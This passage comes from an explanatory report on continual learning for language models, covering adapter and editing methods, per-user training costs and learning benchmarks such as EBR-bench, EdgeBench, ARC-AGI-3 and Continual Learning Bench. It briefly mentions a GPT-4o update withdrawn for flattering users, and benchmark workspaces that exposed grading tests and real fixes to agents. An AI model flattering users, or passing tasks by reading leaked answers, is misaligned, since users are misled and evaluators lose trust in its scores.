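| SEAL | An adapter | Training text that the model writes itself | Very little |
| SDFT | The model's weights | Its own predictions when it can see a demonstration | Training stays close to its existing behaviour |
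| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A few slots in a large memory layer | Text containing new facts | Slots that other text relies on stay fixed |
| Test-time training | Some weights, during use | The text it is reading | The software resets the weights afterwards |
| Continual backpropagation | All weights, with little-used units restarted | Ordinary training errors | Restarts affect only units that contribute little |

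**Low-rank adapters.** Microsoft researchers introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, in 2021. It leaves a layer's weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is active, it affects how the model processes every input, so it can still cause forgetting. Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and their models' general abilities still declined.

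**Direct editing.** Kevin Meng and colleagues described a well-known version, ROME, in 2022 and tested it on models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. They treated part of a layer as a look-up table. A vector k that represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, goes in, and a vector Wk that carries facts about it comes out. To make the layer return a new vector v instead, a simplified version of the edit is

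W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / |k|²

With this change, W′k is exactly v. The output for another subject changes in proportion to the overlap between that subject's vector and k, as in the date example. ROME reduces these unintended changes by using statistics from ordinary text to steer the edit away from common patterns.

Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that models whose weights had been edited to change a fact often failed on the consequences of the new fact. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that damage builds up as a model receives more edits, first gradually and then abruptly. This would be a problem for an accountant's assistant, which would need a steady series of edits.

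**Self-generated training data.** A plain passage is often poor training material, as the Wikipedia experiment suggests. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had the model rewrite it first. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes out its implications as training text.
2. The software trains an adapter on that text.
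3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The developers reinforce the kinds of training text that led to better answers.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly after training on the passages alone, and 47.0 per cent with SEAL. However, its accuracy on earlier passages declined as it trained on new ones, because the method includes nothing specifically to prevent forgetting.

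**Self-distillation.** A model usually does a task better when it can see a worked example. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses this effect. One copy of the model, the student, attempts a task. Another copy, the teacher, reads the same attempt with a demonstration in its context window. Training adjusts the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's, so the student behaves more as if it had seen the demonstration. Because the student trains on its own attempts, its weights should change less than if it trained on text written by someone else.

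Newer evidence casts doubt on how much protection this provides. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) found that SDFT lowered average scores on general tests by between 14.7 and 25.0 points, depending on the subject the model was learning. After training on science, the model's score for following instructions fell from 85.6 to 25.3. Confining the science updates to a limited subspace of the weights reduced the average loss on general tests from 24.0 points to 1.5, but the model also learned less science, scoring 82.9 instead of 88.1.

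**Sparse memory fine-tuning.** In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model a memory layer with about a million slots, of which each token reads only a few dozen. They trained only the slots that new text used unusually often compared with ordinary text. The model's score on an existing set of questions fell by 89 per cent after full fine-tuning on new facts, by 71 per cent with LoRA, and by 11 per cent with this method, for a similar amount of learning. This method addresses overlap most directly, and the results are impressive for a small model, but it requires a memory layer, which standard transformers lack.

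In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon and colleagues had models of up to 3 billion parameters train on a document while reading it, by predicting each next token. This stores information about the document in some of the weights, so the model does not need a cache that keeps growing as it reads. Software normally resets those weights before the next document. The reset fully protects the model's old abilities, but it also erases what the model learned from the document unless the operator has saved the altered weights.

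**Continual backpropagation** is an algorithm that addresses a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues trained networks on 2,000 image-sorting tasks in a row. With ordinary training, accuracy on each new task fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the end. Their algorithm tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer and regularly resets a tiny share of the least useful ones. A reset unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not immediately disturb the output.

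The networks kept learning, but nothing in the algorithm stops training from overwriting units that are in use. Sutton's confidence that catastrophic forgetting can be cured must therefore be based on more than the published version. The researchers tested that version on image recognition and simulated robots, not on language models.

### Prompt changes versus weight changes

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) puts eight methods through the same series of tests on one model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Its abstract describes a contrast between methods that rewrite the prompt, which learn fast and forget, and methods based on distillation, which accumulate knowledge more steadily but have trouble with outdated facts. GEPA is the clearest example of the first kind. According to *Learning, Fast and Slow*, it maintains a pool of prompts and repeats four steps:

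1. Choose a prompt that no other prompt in the pool beats on every example.
2. Run the model with that prompt on a few tasks.
3. Have a separate model diagnose the failures and edit the prompt.
4. Score the new prompt, add it to the pool and discard any that are now clearly worse.

The contrast also appears when the model is trained on unrelated subjects in turn. It learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA improved the financial score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above where they started.

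However, GEPA's forgetting is milder. The weights never changed, and the financial prompt fell out of use only because the experiment carried a single prompt from one stage to the next. An operator could save the old prompt and reuse it for financial questions, much as Cheng and colleagues stored repair instructions by type of program. Saving an adapter for each subject would preserve weight changes in the same way. Both methods require the software to identify the subject at hand.

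The results were different for changed facts. The researchers took four Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026, trained the model on 500 changed facts at each of three stages, and tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 stable ones. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.24 at the last stage, but it had an advantage because its optimiser received scores on the test set of changed facts. Its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT scored lower on changed facts, and its score on stable facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15.

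Much of that damage was an artefact of the test, in which many of the "changed facts" were just reformatted entries or reordered lists. In a cleaned-up version with fairer scoring, SDFT preserved the model's knowledge of the stable facts but didn't teach it the changed ones. The most effective method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each question several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. It reached about 0.22 at the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, which is a small difference on a test of 50 questions.

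SDFT's failure here is weak evidence against the original method. In the original, the teacher receives a demonstration, which gives it information the student lacks. In this adaptation, the teacher was the model from the previous stage, which pulls the student towards that model's existing predictions. Training was also very light, with each method going through 500 facts once in about 16 updates. Plain fine-tuning did not learn the facts either.

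GRPO did badly when the feedback was noisy. When the task was to predict from company filings whether a share price would rise over the next 30 days, GRPO's accuracy dropped for both past and future years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 per cent, but the last score comes from only 50 filings and could easily be chance.

Training did help in an email application, where each step depended on the one before. The 8-billion-parameter model completed no three-step sequences at first and 40 per cent after fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts. A written playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Both approaches work, but the best choice seems to depend on whether the system has to learn a procedure, replace a fact or find a weak pattern. These results all come from one family of fairly small models. *Continual Learning Bench*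 (2026) tests frontier systems, but only with methods that keep experience in the context window or an external store.

### Training on stored experience

The approaches fail in different cases, so a system can combine them and choose which to use for each skill. Yang and colleagues' ENGRAM does this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

ENGRAM accepts a skill for training once it has two successful demonstrations. Yang and colleagues found that waiting until the model is reasonably good at the skill excludes useful material, because a model can learn from a stronger model's demonstrations before it has ever succeeded itself. With that stricter rule, success on the household tasks fell from 90.3 to 85.8 per cent.

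ENGRAM's two checks before retiring notes catch different problems. The trained model had become worse than the original model with notes at parsing questions that combine several facts, so ENGRAM kept the notes for those questions. It had become better at questions with several answers but still got at least half of them wrong, so ENGRAM kept those notes too. The overall score was 70.9 when ENGRAM chose which records to retire, compared with 67.6 when the researchers retired the same number at random.

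After training, the model also processed 43 per cent less input text on household tasks than the original model did with notes, but each task took 66 seconds instead of 44.

The main limitation is that these experiments used a single round of training, starting from the original model. They show that a system can move some of its experience into its weights and check that this worked, but not that it could do so every week for a year, when forgetting would build up.

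### Does the model use what it has learned?

A model may also pass a test of recall and still fail to use a new fact when it matters. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, introduces a benchmark for this called ImprintBench. It automatically builds questions from recent news, changes to open-source software and the evolving histories of individual users. The questions cover six abilities, which the example of Harrow can illustrate:

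| Ability | What the assistant would have to do |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | State how Harrow writes dates |
| Temporal update | Give the new format after Harrow changes it |
| Referential resolution | Answer when the accountant writes "the client we discussed on Monday" |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Combine the format with the payment terms to find a due date |
| Implicit relevance | Apply the format while checking for late payments, although nobody mentions dates |
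| Boundary awareness | Recognise that it has no information about another client's format |

Both retrieval and training failed systematically on the benchmark. Training a fact into the weights does not guarantee that the model will use it everywhere, although Xu and colleagues claim this as the advantage of weights over notes. A model that has learned a sentence about Harrow may produce it only when a question resembles that sentence. Retrieval can also miss a fact whose relevance is implicit, since a system can only retrieve a note if something prompts it to look.

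### Why providers rarely train a model for each user

One person supplies little data. An accountant who corrected her assistant five times a week would need almost two years to produce 500 examples, the number Qwen3-8B received at each stage. She would also correct a narrow range of mistakes, and narrow data seems to cause more forgetting.

Her feedback would be hard to interpret, too. She may accept an answer because it is right or because she hasn't checked it. People also reward answers that please them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

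Storing an adapter for each user would be manageable, but storing a full copy of the model for each would not. The model with about 70 billion weights in the earlier cache example takes up 140 GB, so copies for a million users would need 140,000 terabytes. A rank-16 adapter on two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices in each of the 80 layers would have about 42 million weights and take up 84 MB, or 84 terabytes for a million users. By comparison, the note "Harrow: year, day, month" takes up less than 30 bytes as text.

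Running the models is a harder problem. Providers keep costs down by processing many users' requests together on one copy of the weights. Software can apply different adapters within the same batch, but it has to keep loading them, and whenever an adapter changes, the saved keys and values from old conversations no longer match it. Training adds to the cost. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a stage of training took up to an hour on eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained for. When the provider releases a better model, it can reuse the notes but has to train a new adapter on experience that it may no longer have.

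If each person has a separate adapter, the provider can honour a request to delete everything by deleting that adapter. Removing one conversation is harder, since it means retraining the adapter without it or going back to an earlier version. In a shared model, one user's information could appear in an answer to another. ENGRAM's archive of retired notes would not help with deletion. Yang and colleagues point out that removing a record from retrieval does not erase its effect on the weights. Separate adapters would also make testing before release harder, because the provider would have a million slightly different models, each changing every week.

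### What companies offered by late 2026

The large providers' best-known personalization features, such as ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, rely on stored text. In *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, Hornstein describes First Person Labs, a seven-month-old start-up that wants models to become more personal than ChatGPT or Claude Code.

Other companies are more explicit about weights. Thinking Machines, founded by Mira Murati, plans to give users tools to train models for their own needs. Arkolith's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Bets on Models Users Can Train* describes this plan as a statement of strategy, without a launch date for a new model. Gwern's *guardian angel* proposes a personal model that keeps training on its user's data as it runs, and Gwern has founded a start-up to pursue the idea. Personal AI's *Welcome to MODEL-1* advertises a unique model for each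 person but gives no technical details, so it is weak evidence that anyone has solved the problems above.

The best-documented commercial work trains one adapter for a whole organisation. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), the start-up Engram (unrelated to Yang and colleagues' system of the same name) gives models a fixed set of notes about a workspace and trains them by reinforcement learning to answer questions using those notes. The workspaces were a fictional law firm with about 100 million tokens of files, a fictional office-supplies business and Engram's own internal documents. For two of them, Engram used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Engram, which has a commercial interest in the results, reports that accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points and that training cost 5 to 30 per cent as much as building the notes.

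Pooling a whole organisation's questions overcomes the shortage of data and spreads the cost of one adapter over many users. Engram's founders wanted to put a team's knowledge into the weights, but in these experiments the facts stayed in the notes, and the model learned in its weights which notes to read and when to check the original files. The benefit survived 23 million tokens of edits to the notes without retraining. If Harrow changed its date format, someone could correct the note, and the trained model would still find it.

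## Do agents get better by practising the same task?

Engram trained its models to use notes it had already prepared. Most agents get no such training and have to write their own notes while they work. Researchers can test how well an agent learns that way by giving it the same task repeatedly and seeing whether its scores rise. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built a benchmark for this from a board game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the benchmark as a proxy for learning "on the job", the ability that Patel found missing.

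### Ten playthroughs and a notebook

In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives. The researchers chose it because few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorised it in training, and because it consists almost entirely of cards and needs very little spatial reasoning. The benchmark uses the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours. A player can complete up to 21 objectives in that time but has to discover what they are.

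An agent normally plays this segment ten times. Only the last two count, and the agent is told this, so it can use the first eight to experiment. It has the rulebook, a card database, a map and a directory for notes. The harness compacts the context several times per playthrough, so the agent keeps specific lessons only if it writes them down.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below 20 objectives, the score of one experienced human player. Newer models outscored older ones, but only because they started with higher scores.

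Much of the problem was poor tactics. Attacks in this game cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. If ordinary play also uses up one card per round, a 24-card deck lasts for

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds, while random play takes 3.5 and gets 5.3. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, not much better than random play. The agents often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were causing the fatigue.

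The models also experimented too little. Players build their own decks, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch AI counted 32 broad types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some models never tried another.

The researchers then gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of, but the agents gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide, which recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to follow, helped more. So in July the agents had at least some trouble applying general advice, which better notes alone would not have fixed.

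### How much agents gained from practice by October

In late July, Epoch AI introduced a more direct measure of learning. It runs each model under two conditions, one with ten playthroughs and one with only two, and compares the results:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs with no practice

This is the learning gain defined earlier, measured in objectives. Both terms are the best of two games, so neither benefits from extra attempts. The best of two rolls of a die averages 4.5, and the best of ten averages 5.8 through chance alone. If the researchers had compared the best of ten games with the best of two, an agent that learned nothing would still have appeared to improve.

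At first, the learning scores were zero or negative, within the margin of error. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives, nearly a quarter of the total, with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting. Other frontier models gained two to three. The agent has to find out which objectives count, so part of such a gain may come from listing them in its notes rather than from better play, though people also have to learn what counts.

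More recent models have done better still. Benjamin Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The claim that they are the first is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's five objectives, unless that gain was specific to the one setting. Either way, July's main finding no longer holds for the best models.

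The gains from practice still seem to end quickly. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them in September because the extra games had little effect and cost a lot. Human players can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

### The human players

The human comparison comes from an experiment that ran from 15 July to 15 August 2026. Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out. Some already knew the game. Participants earned $30 an hour, with bonuses for scoring at least 10 and at least 15. They played through a text interface that gave them almost exactly the information the agents had. They could stop before the tenth playthrough if they declared in advance which two games would count.

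A person can't start again without the memory of earlier games, so the researchers measured human learning differently, by subtracting the best of each person's first two games from the best of the two that counted. This may overstate how much people learned, because they knew that their early games would not count, whereas an agent with only two playthroughs is told to score as high as possible immediately. However, Epoch AI reviewed the transcripts and found nobody who had treated the early games as throwaways. Participants who already knew the game had less left to learn, which biases the measure in the other direction. The comparison "almost as much as humans" is rough because there were only 13 participants, all from one circle of acquaintances.

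Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, frontier models' absolute scores have averaged above the median human's. They have occasionally matched the best human, who completed all 21 objectives.

### The card that GPT-6 Astra exploited

At first, Astra did even better. According to Epoch AI's page on Ou's work, it got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it skip much of the game, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card too, but none had exploited it fully, although the best human player had.

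In September Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from all the reference material. It accepted that the strategy was legitimate, but wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". In tests on several other leading models, the ban made no significant difference to their scores.

The ban makes sense for a benchmark, but employers often want experienced workers to find tricks like this. Astra's perfect final score doesn't show whether it learned the trick from experience, because it could have discovered the card's power either by playing or by reading the card database before its first game.

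### What the outside audit found

Epoch AI paid Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, to review the first version of EBR-bench in July. By Epoch AI's account, the auditors found the game itself "extremely well constructed" but thought that the set-up prevented models from showing all they could learn. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies, and left contradictions in them. The auditors also found a bug in the game software, which Epoch AI fixed in August. The auditors gave no overall verdict because their review format was not yet standardised.

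| Auditors' suggestion | Epoch AI's response | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test without notes or compaction | Used the two-playthrough comparison instead | Models compact several times per game, so turning it off is impractical |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined | Keeping notes in order is part of the ability being measured |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Declined, after trying 18 | Little effect for a large extra cost |
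| Warn agents before compaction and time it to breaks in the game | Declined | Coping with compaction is part of the ability too |
| Use one compaction method for every model | Declined, though it found the idea compelling | People will use models with their providers' own methods |

These replies are reasonable if the aim is to measure agents as customers would find them. But a low score on such a test is weak evidence of what a model could learn with better software. The audit therefore weakens the negative result in July more than it weakens the later gains, because a poor set-up can hide learning but is unlikely to produce false gains. Settings can matter as much as practice. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, when the harness compacted its context at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its window. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower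 with the same change.

### Twelve hours on one task

A week after Epoch AI's July report, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published much more favourable results for two of the same models. *EdgeBench* (2026) contains 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games, which take human experts 57 hours on average. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time and submit its work to a separate judge, which scores the work against hidden criteria and returns feedback.

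The researchers analysed about 38,000 hours of such work. Progress on a single task was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. But when they averaged over all the tasks, each of the five models they tested followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β determines how steeply it rises. Suppose S_max is 60 points and t_mid is 2 hours. After 4 hours, the score is 60 / (1 + 2/4) = 40 with β = 1, and 60 / (1 + (2/4)²) = 48 with β = 2.

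| Hours | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| 12 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| 24 | 55.4 | 59.6 |

With β = 1, the second 12 hours add only 4 points. The real curves flatten similarly. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five, averaged 39.0 after 2 hours and 51.3 after 12.

The curve accounts for at least 99.7 per cent of the variation in each model's average score. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the run to within about a point. But other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one, so the data support an S shape much more strongly than this particular formula.

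*EdgeBench* also compares models of different ages. To separate learning from prior knowledge, the researchers picked 18 tasks on which all the models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points, and measured how much each model's score rose in two hours. The gain was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Across the leading models, it tended to double about every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions beat their previous best, though these models did not consistently submit more often.

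The researchers call this gain "learning speed", but some of it may be general ability. If two programmers write equally bad first drafts, the better one will still fix hers faster. The doubling also can't continue for long, because the maximum score is 100 and a model that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points.

### Learning or longer search?

S(t) is the best score so far, so it can never fall, and an agent that learns nothing can still raise it by trying again. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one success is then 47 per cent after six attempts (1 − 0.9⁶) and 72 per cent after twelve.

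Luck can even produce the EdgeBench curve exactly. Imagine that an agent with no memory has a fixed chance per hour of solving each task, and that most tasks are hard and a few are easy. If these hourly rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/t_mid, the expected share of tasks solved after t hours is

1 − 1/(1 + t/t_mid) = 1/(1 + t_mid/t)

This is the same curve with β = 1. Other mixtures of easy and hard tasks give curves with a smaller β. A rough fit to the published scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours puts β at about 1 for Opus 4.8 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other four models. Luck could produce values in this range. *EdgeBench* derives the curve from a theory in which each solved part of a task helps the agent solve other parts. The theory may be right, but the close fit doesn't establish it.

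The researchers tested whether repeated attempts alone could explain the improvement. On 17 tasks, they compared one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8, in which it kept its files and feedback, with the best of six separate two-hour attempts, each started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. Repeated attempts therefore can't explain the continuous runs' full score, although they can account for most of it.

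The 6.9-point difference still combines two effects, because an agent that works continuously keeps both the lessons of its failures and its half-finished program. The restarted agent has to write the program again every two hours, which would be a handicap even if it remembered every lesson. Researchers could separate the two effects by deleting the program and keeping the notes, or the reverse.

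EBR-bench comes close to the first of these. Each playthrough starts the game over, so an agent can carry over only its notes and summaries. This may explain why Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved over a long run on EdgeBench but not with practice on the board game. They could build on work they had already done, but were poor at turning experience into advice for a fresh start. EdgeBench also gives far more feedback, since an agent can submit hundreds of versions in a run.

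One run shows more clearly how agents use that feedback. A GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point, but the failures changed what it tried next. When general changes to its signal processing stopped helping, the judge's feedback on each component showed that the weakest part was its estimate of how the two black holes moved. The agent then concentrated on that part, which a blind search would not have singled out, and raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0 in an hour and 17 submissions. However, this was learning about one problem, and the agent may have finished no better at analysing signals in general.

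*EdgeBench* tested where agents keep what they learn during a run by comparing Opus 4.8 with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens on 42 tasks, with the same files and software. The larger window led by 5.8 points after 2 hours and 4.4 after 12, so files and summaries did not fully replace having the original text in view. But the lead shrank slightly over time, which suggests that the larger window's main benefit was not that it let the agent accumulate more lessons. GPT-5.5 did better on EBR-bench with earlier compaction, which is another reason not to assume that a longer context always helps.

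### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests learning over a much shorter period. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and counted how many actions they needed, because an agent that needs fewer actions has learned more from each one.

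Scores rose very fast in 2026. The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), reported that frontier models scored below 1 per cent. The July figure below comes from *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September figures from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both by ARC Prize. The November results come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

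| Date | Model | Standard set-up (%) | Adapted set-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Under 1 | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | Not reported |

The two set-ups differ in what the model can carry from one step of a game to the next. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted one uses the provider's own software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9 per cent score and describes the benchmark as saturated. With the standard set-up, the same model scored no more than a third of the maximum.

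Neither set-up changes the weights, so the gap comes from what the system stores and how it uses it. The gap was largest when the model did little reasoning. At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with its own notes and 98.0 per cent with the adapted software. At the highest setting, the figures were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. Astra could evidently work out the games, but its notes often didn't preserve what it needed. ARC Prize nevertheless found the notes unusually precise. Astra wrote them in a compact shorthand it had invented, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order.

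With the adapted software and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Patel's estimate that models learn far less than people from each example is about training, whereas within a game Astra needed less experience than most people when its reasoning stayed available. ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether Astra would play better a week later, after the software had cleared the session. The games also have definite goals and fixed rules, so what a player learns about how something behaves stays true for the rest of the game. In accounting work, a client can change its date format without telling anyone.

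## Does experience on one task help with the next?

An accountant who has spent a month on one client's accounts usually finishes the next client's books faster, even though all the figures are new. Repeated practice on a single game cannot test for this kind of carry-over.

Ordinary benchmarks cannot test whether experience on one task helps with the next. Their designers make the questions varied and independent, so one question contains little that would help with another. Giving the questions to an agent in sequence does not solve the problem, because a stronger model will score higher without learning anything, and stored experience may only distract the agent. On GAIA, a set of unrelated questions for AI assistants, *XferAgent* (2026) reports that with one model, every rival memory method did worse than no memory.

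### Separating learning from skill

Learning gain, the difference between a system's scores with and without its experience, separates the two. Over a series of tasks, the system keeps its experience in a "stateful" run and starts every task afresh in a "stateless" one. *Continual Learning Bench*, which researchers from two American universities and the company Snorkel AI published in June 2026, divides the difference by the room for improvement:

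normalised learning gain = (stateful score − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

Rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.90 to 0.95 both count as gains of 50 per cent, because each closes half the remaining gap to a perfect score.

In one of the benchmark's domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database and can earn up to one point for each. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, earned 8.20 points when it started every question afresh and 22.05 when it kept its experience:

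(22.05 − 8.20) / (40 − 8.20) = 13.85 / 31.80 = 0.436

It therefore captured about 44 per cent of the available improvement.

A system can have a high gain and still perform poorly. On a task about patient survival, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest final score of the 12 systems but the largest raw gain, because its stateless run scored even lower. The researchers also ran each stateless baseline only once, so the published error margins don't account for chance variation in that run.

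### Six domains with something to learn

*Continual Learning Bench* contains 301 tasks in six domains. The tasks within each domain share a hidden structure that a model could not have learned in training but can discover as it works. Something also changes along the way, so memorising alone is not enough. The last column gives Claude Code's normalised gain, calculated from the published scores.

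| Domain | What carries over | What changes | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | Growth rates of stores and products | Which store's data the agent sees | 65 |
| Database questions | Table names, units and quirks | The database, halfway through | 44 |
| Radio monitoring | Channels that transmitters use | More transmitters become active | 35 |
| Poker | Each opponent's fixed habits | The opponent | 7 |
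| Software repairs | Layout of the code and its tests | The code repository | 6 |
| Patient survival | Factors that predict survival | The study and its variables | −13 |

The average is 23.9 per cent, but that figure is not typical of any of the six domains. Experience helped a great deal with some kinds of work and hardly at all with others.

The database task shows what there is to learn. The database holds Amazon product reviews, under deliberately obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. For each question, the agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct one scores

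1 − queries used / 15

Suppose an agent is asked how many verified purchases there were in electronics. If it remembers that electronics reviews are in the table "g2_reviews" and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, it needs one query and scores 0.93. If it has to rediscover this, it might need three queries and would score 0.80.

After question 20, a new database column holds the updated electronics prices, but the old column is still there. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier will get an outdated price without an error message.

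### Full histories and distilled lessons

The simplest method, keeping the whole history in the model's context window, produced the highest average gain, 25.4 per cent, with Sonnet 4.6 at a cost of $30.40 a run. With GPT-5.4, the same method gained 20.1 per cent and cost $18.40 a run, while the ACE playbook gained 8.6 per cent and cost $62.80.

*Continual Learning Bench* overstates its case when it concludes that simple histories outperform dedicated memory systems. Mem0, which extracts individual facts, gained 20.2 per cent with GPT-5.4, as much as the full history. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, whose figures differ slightly from the paper's, Mem0 was ahead by 22.4 to 18.9 per cent in late November. The notepad had mixed results and did badly in poker, where Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) over 120 hands when it treated every hand as new, but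 only 115 when it kept notes.

In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) looked for the cause by deleting stored entries one at a time. On three of the benchmark's domains, 12 to 33 per cent of the entries significantly lowered later scores. Mem0's share was 12 to 13 per cent and ACE's was 19 to 23 per cent, which fits their order on the leaderboard. Some entries relied on information that the agent would not have next time, and others were out of date. Huang and Ma's system stores what the agent directly observed, but holds back generalisations until later tasks support them. It had the highest overall score with all four models they tried.

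Memory systems can still help. In *SCLATE* (2026), which simulates 30 workdays, every memory set-up scored higher than the same agent without memory. But adding a specialised memory system to the harness's own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

### Keeping old knowledge and absorbing new

*Continual Learning Bench* also divides each gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first task after a change, such as a new poker opponent, when the agent can use only its older experience. Plasticity is the gain on the following tasks, when it can also learn from the new conditions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with a full history had almost no stability, so nearly all their improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability but was slower to adapt.

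The stability figures are based on few observations. The database changes only once, so each run includes just one question that tests whether old knowledge survived the change.

The logs show more clearly what goes wrong. One agent, forecasting sales of a bed frame in New York, decided its last forecast had been too high and predicted about 230 sales a year for the next five years. A year later it decided this had been too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 sales a year. It had let one year's result override what it knew about long-run demand. Another agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which the current study did not cover. The agent dismissed those 28 as belonging to "a different study" and gave them all the same figures, even though earlier studies had included relevant evidence.

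The software results are also hard to interpret because the agents could have looked up the answers, with or without any experience. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents' workspaces contained the tests used for grading and the repository's later history, including the real fixes.

The benchmark also leaves out systems that update their weights.

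### Longer and more varied work

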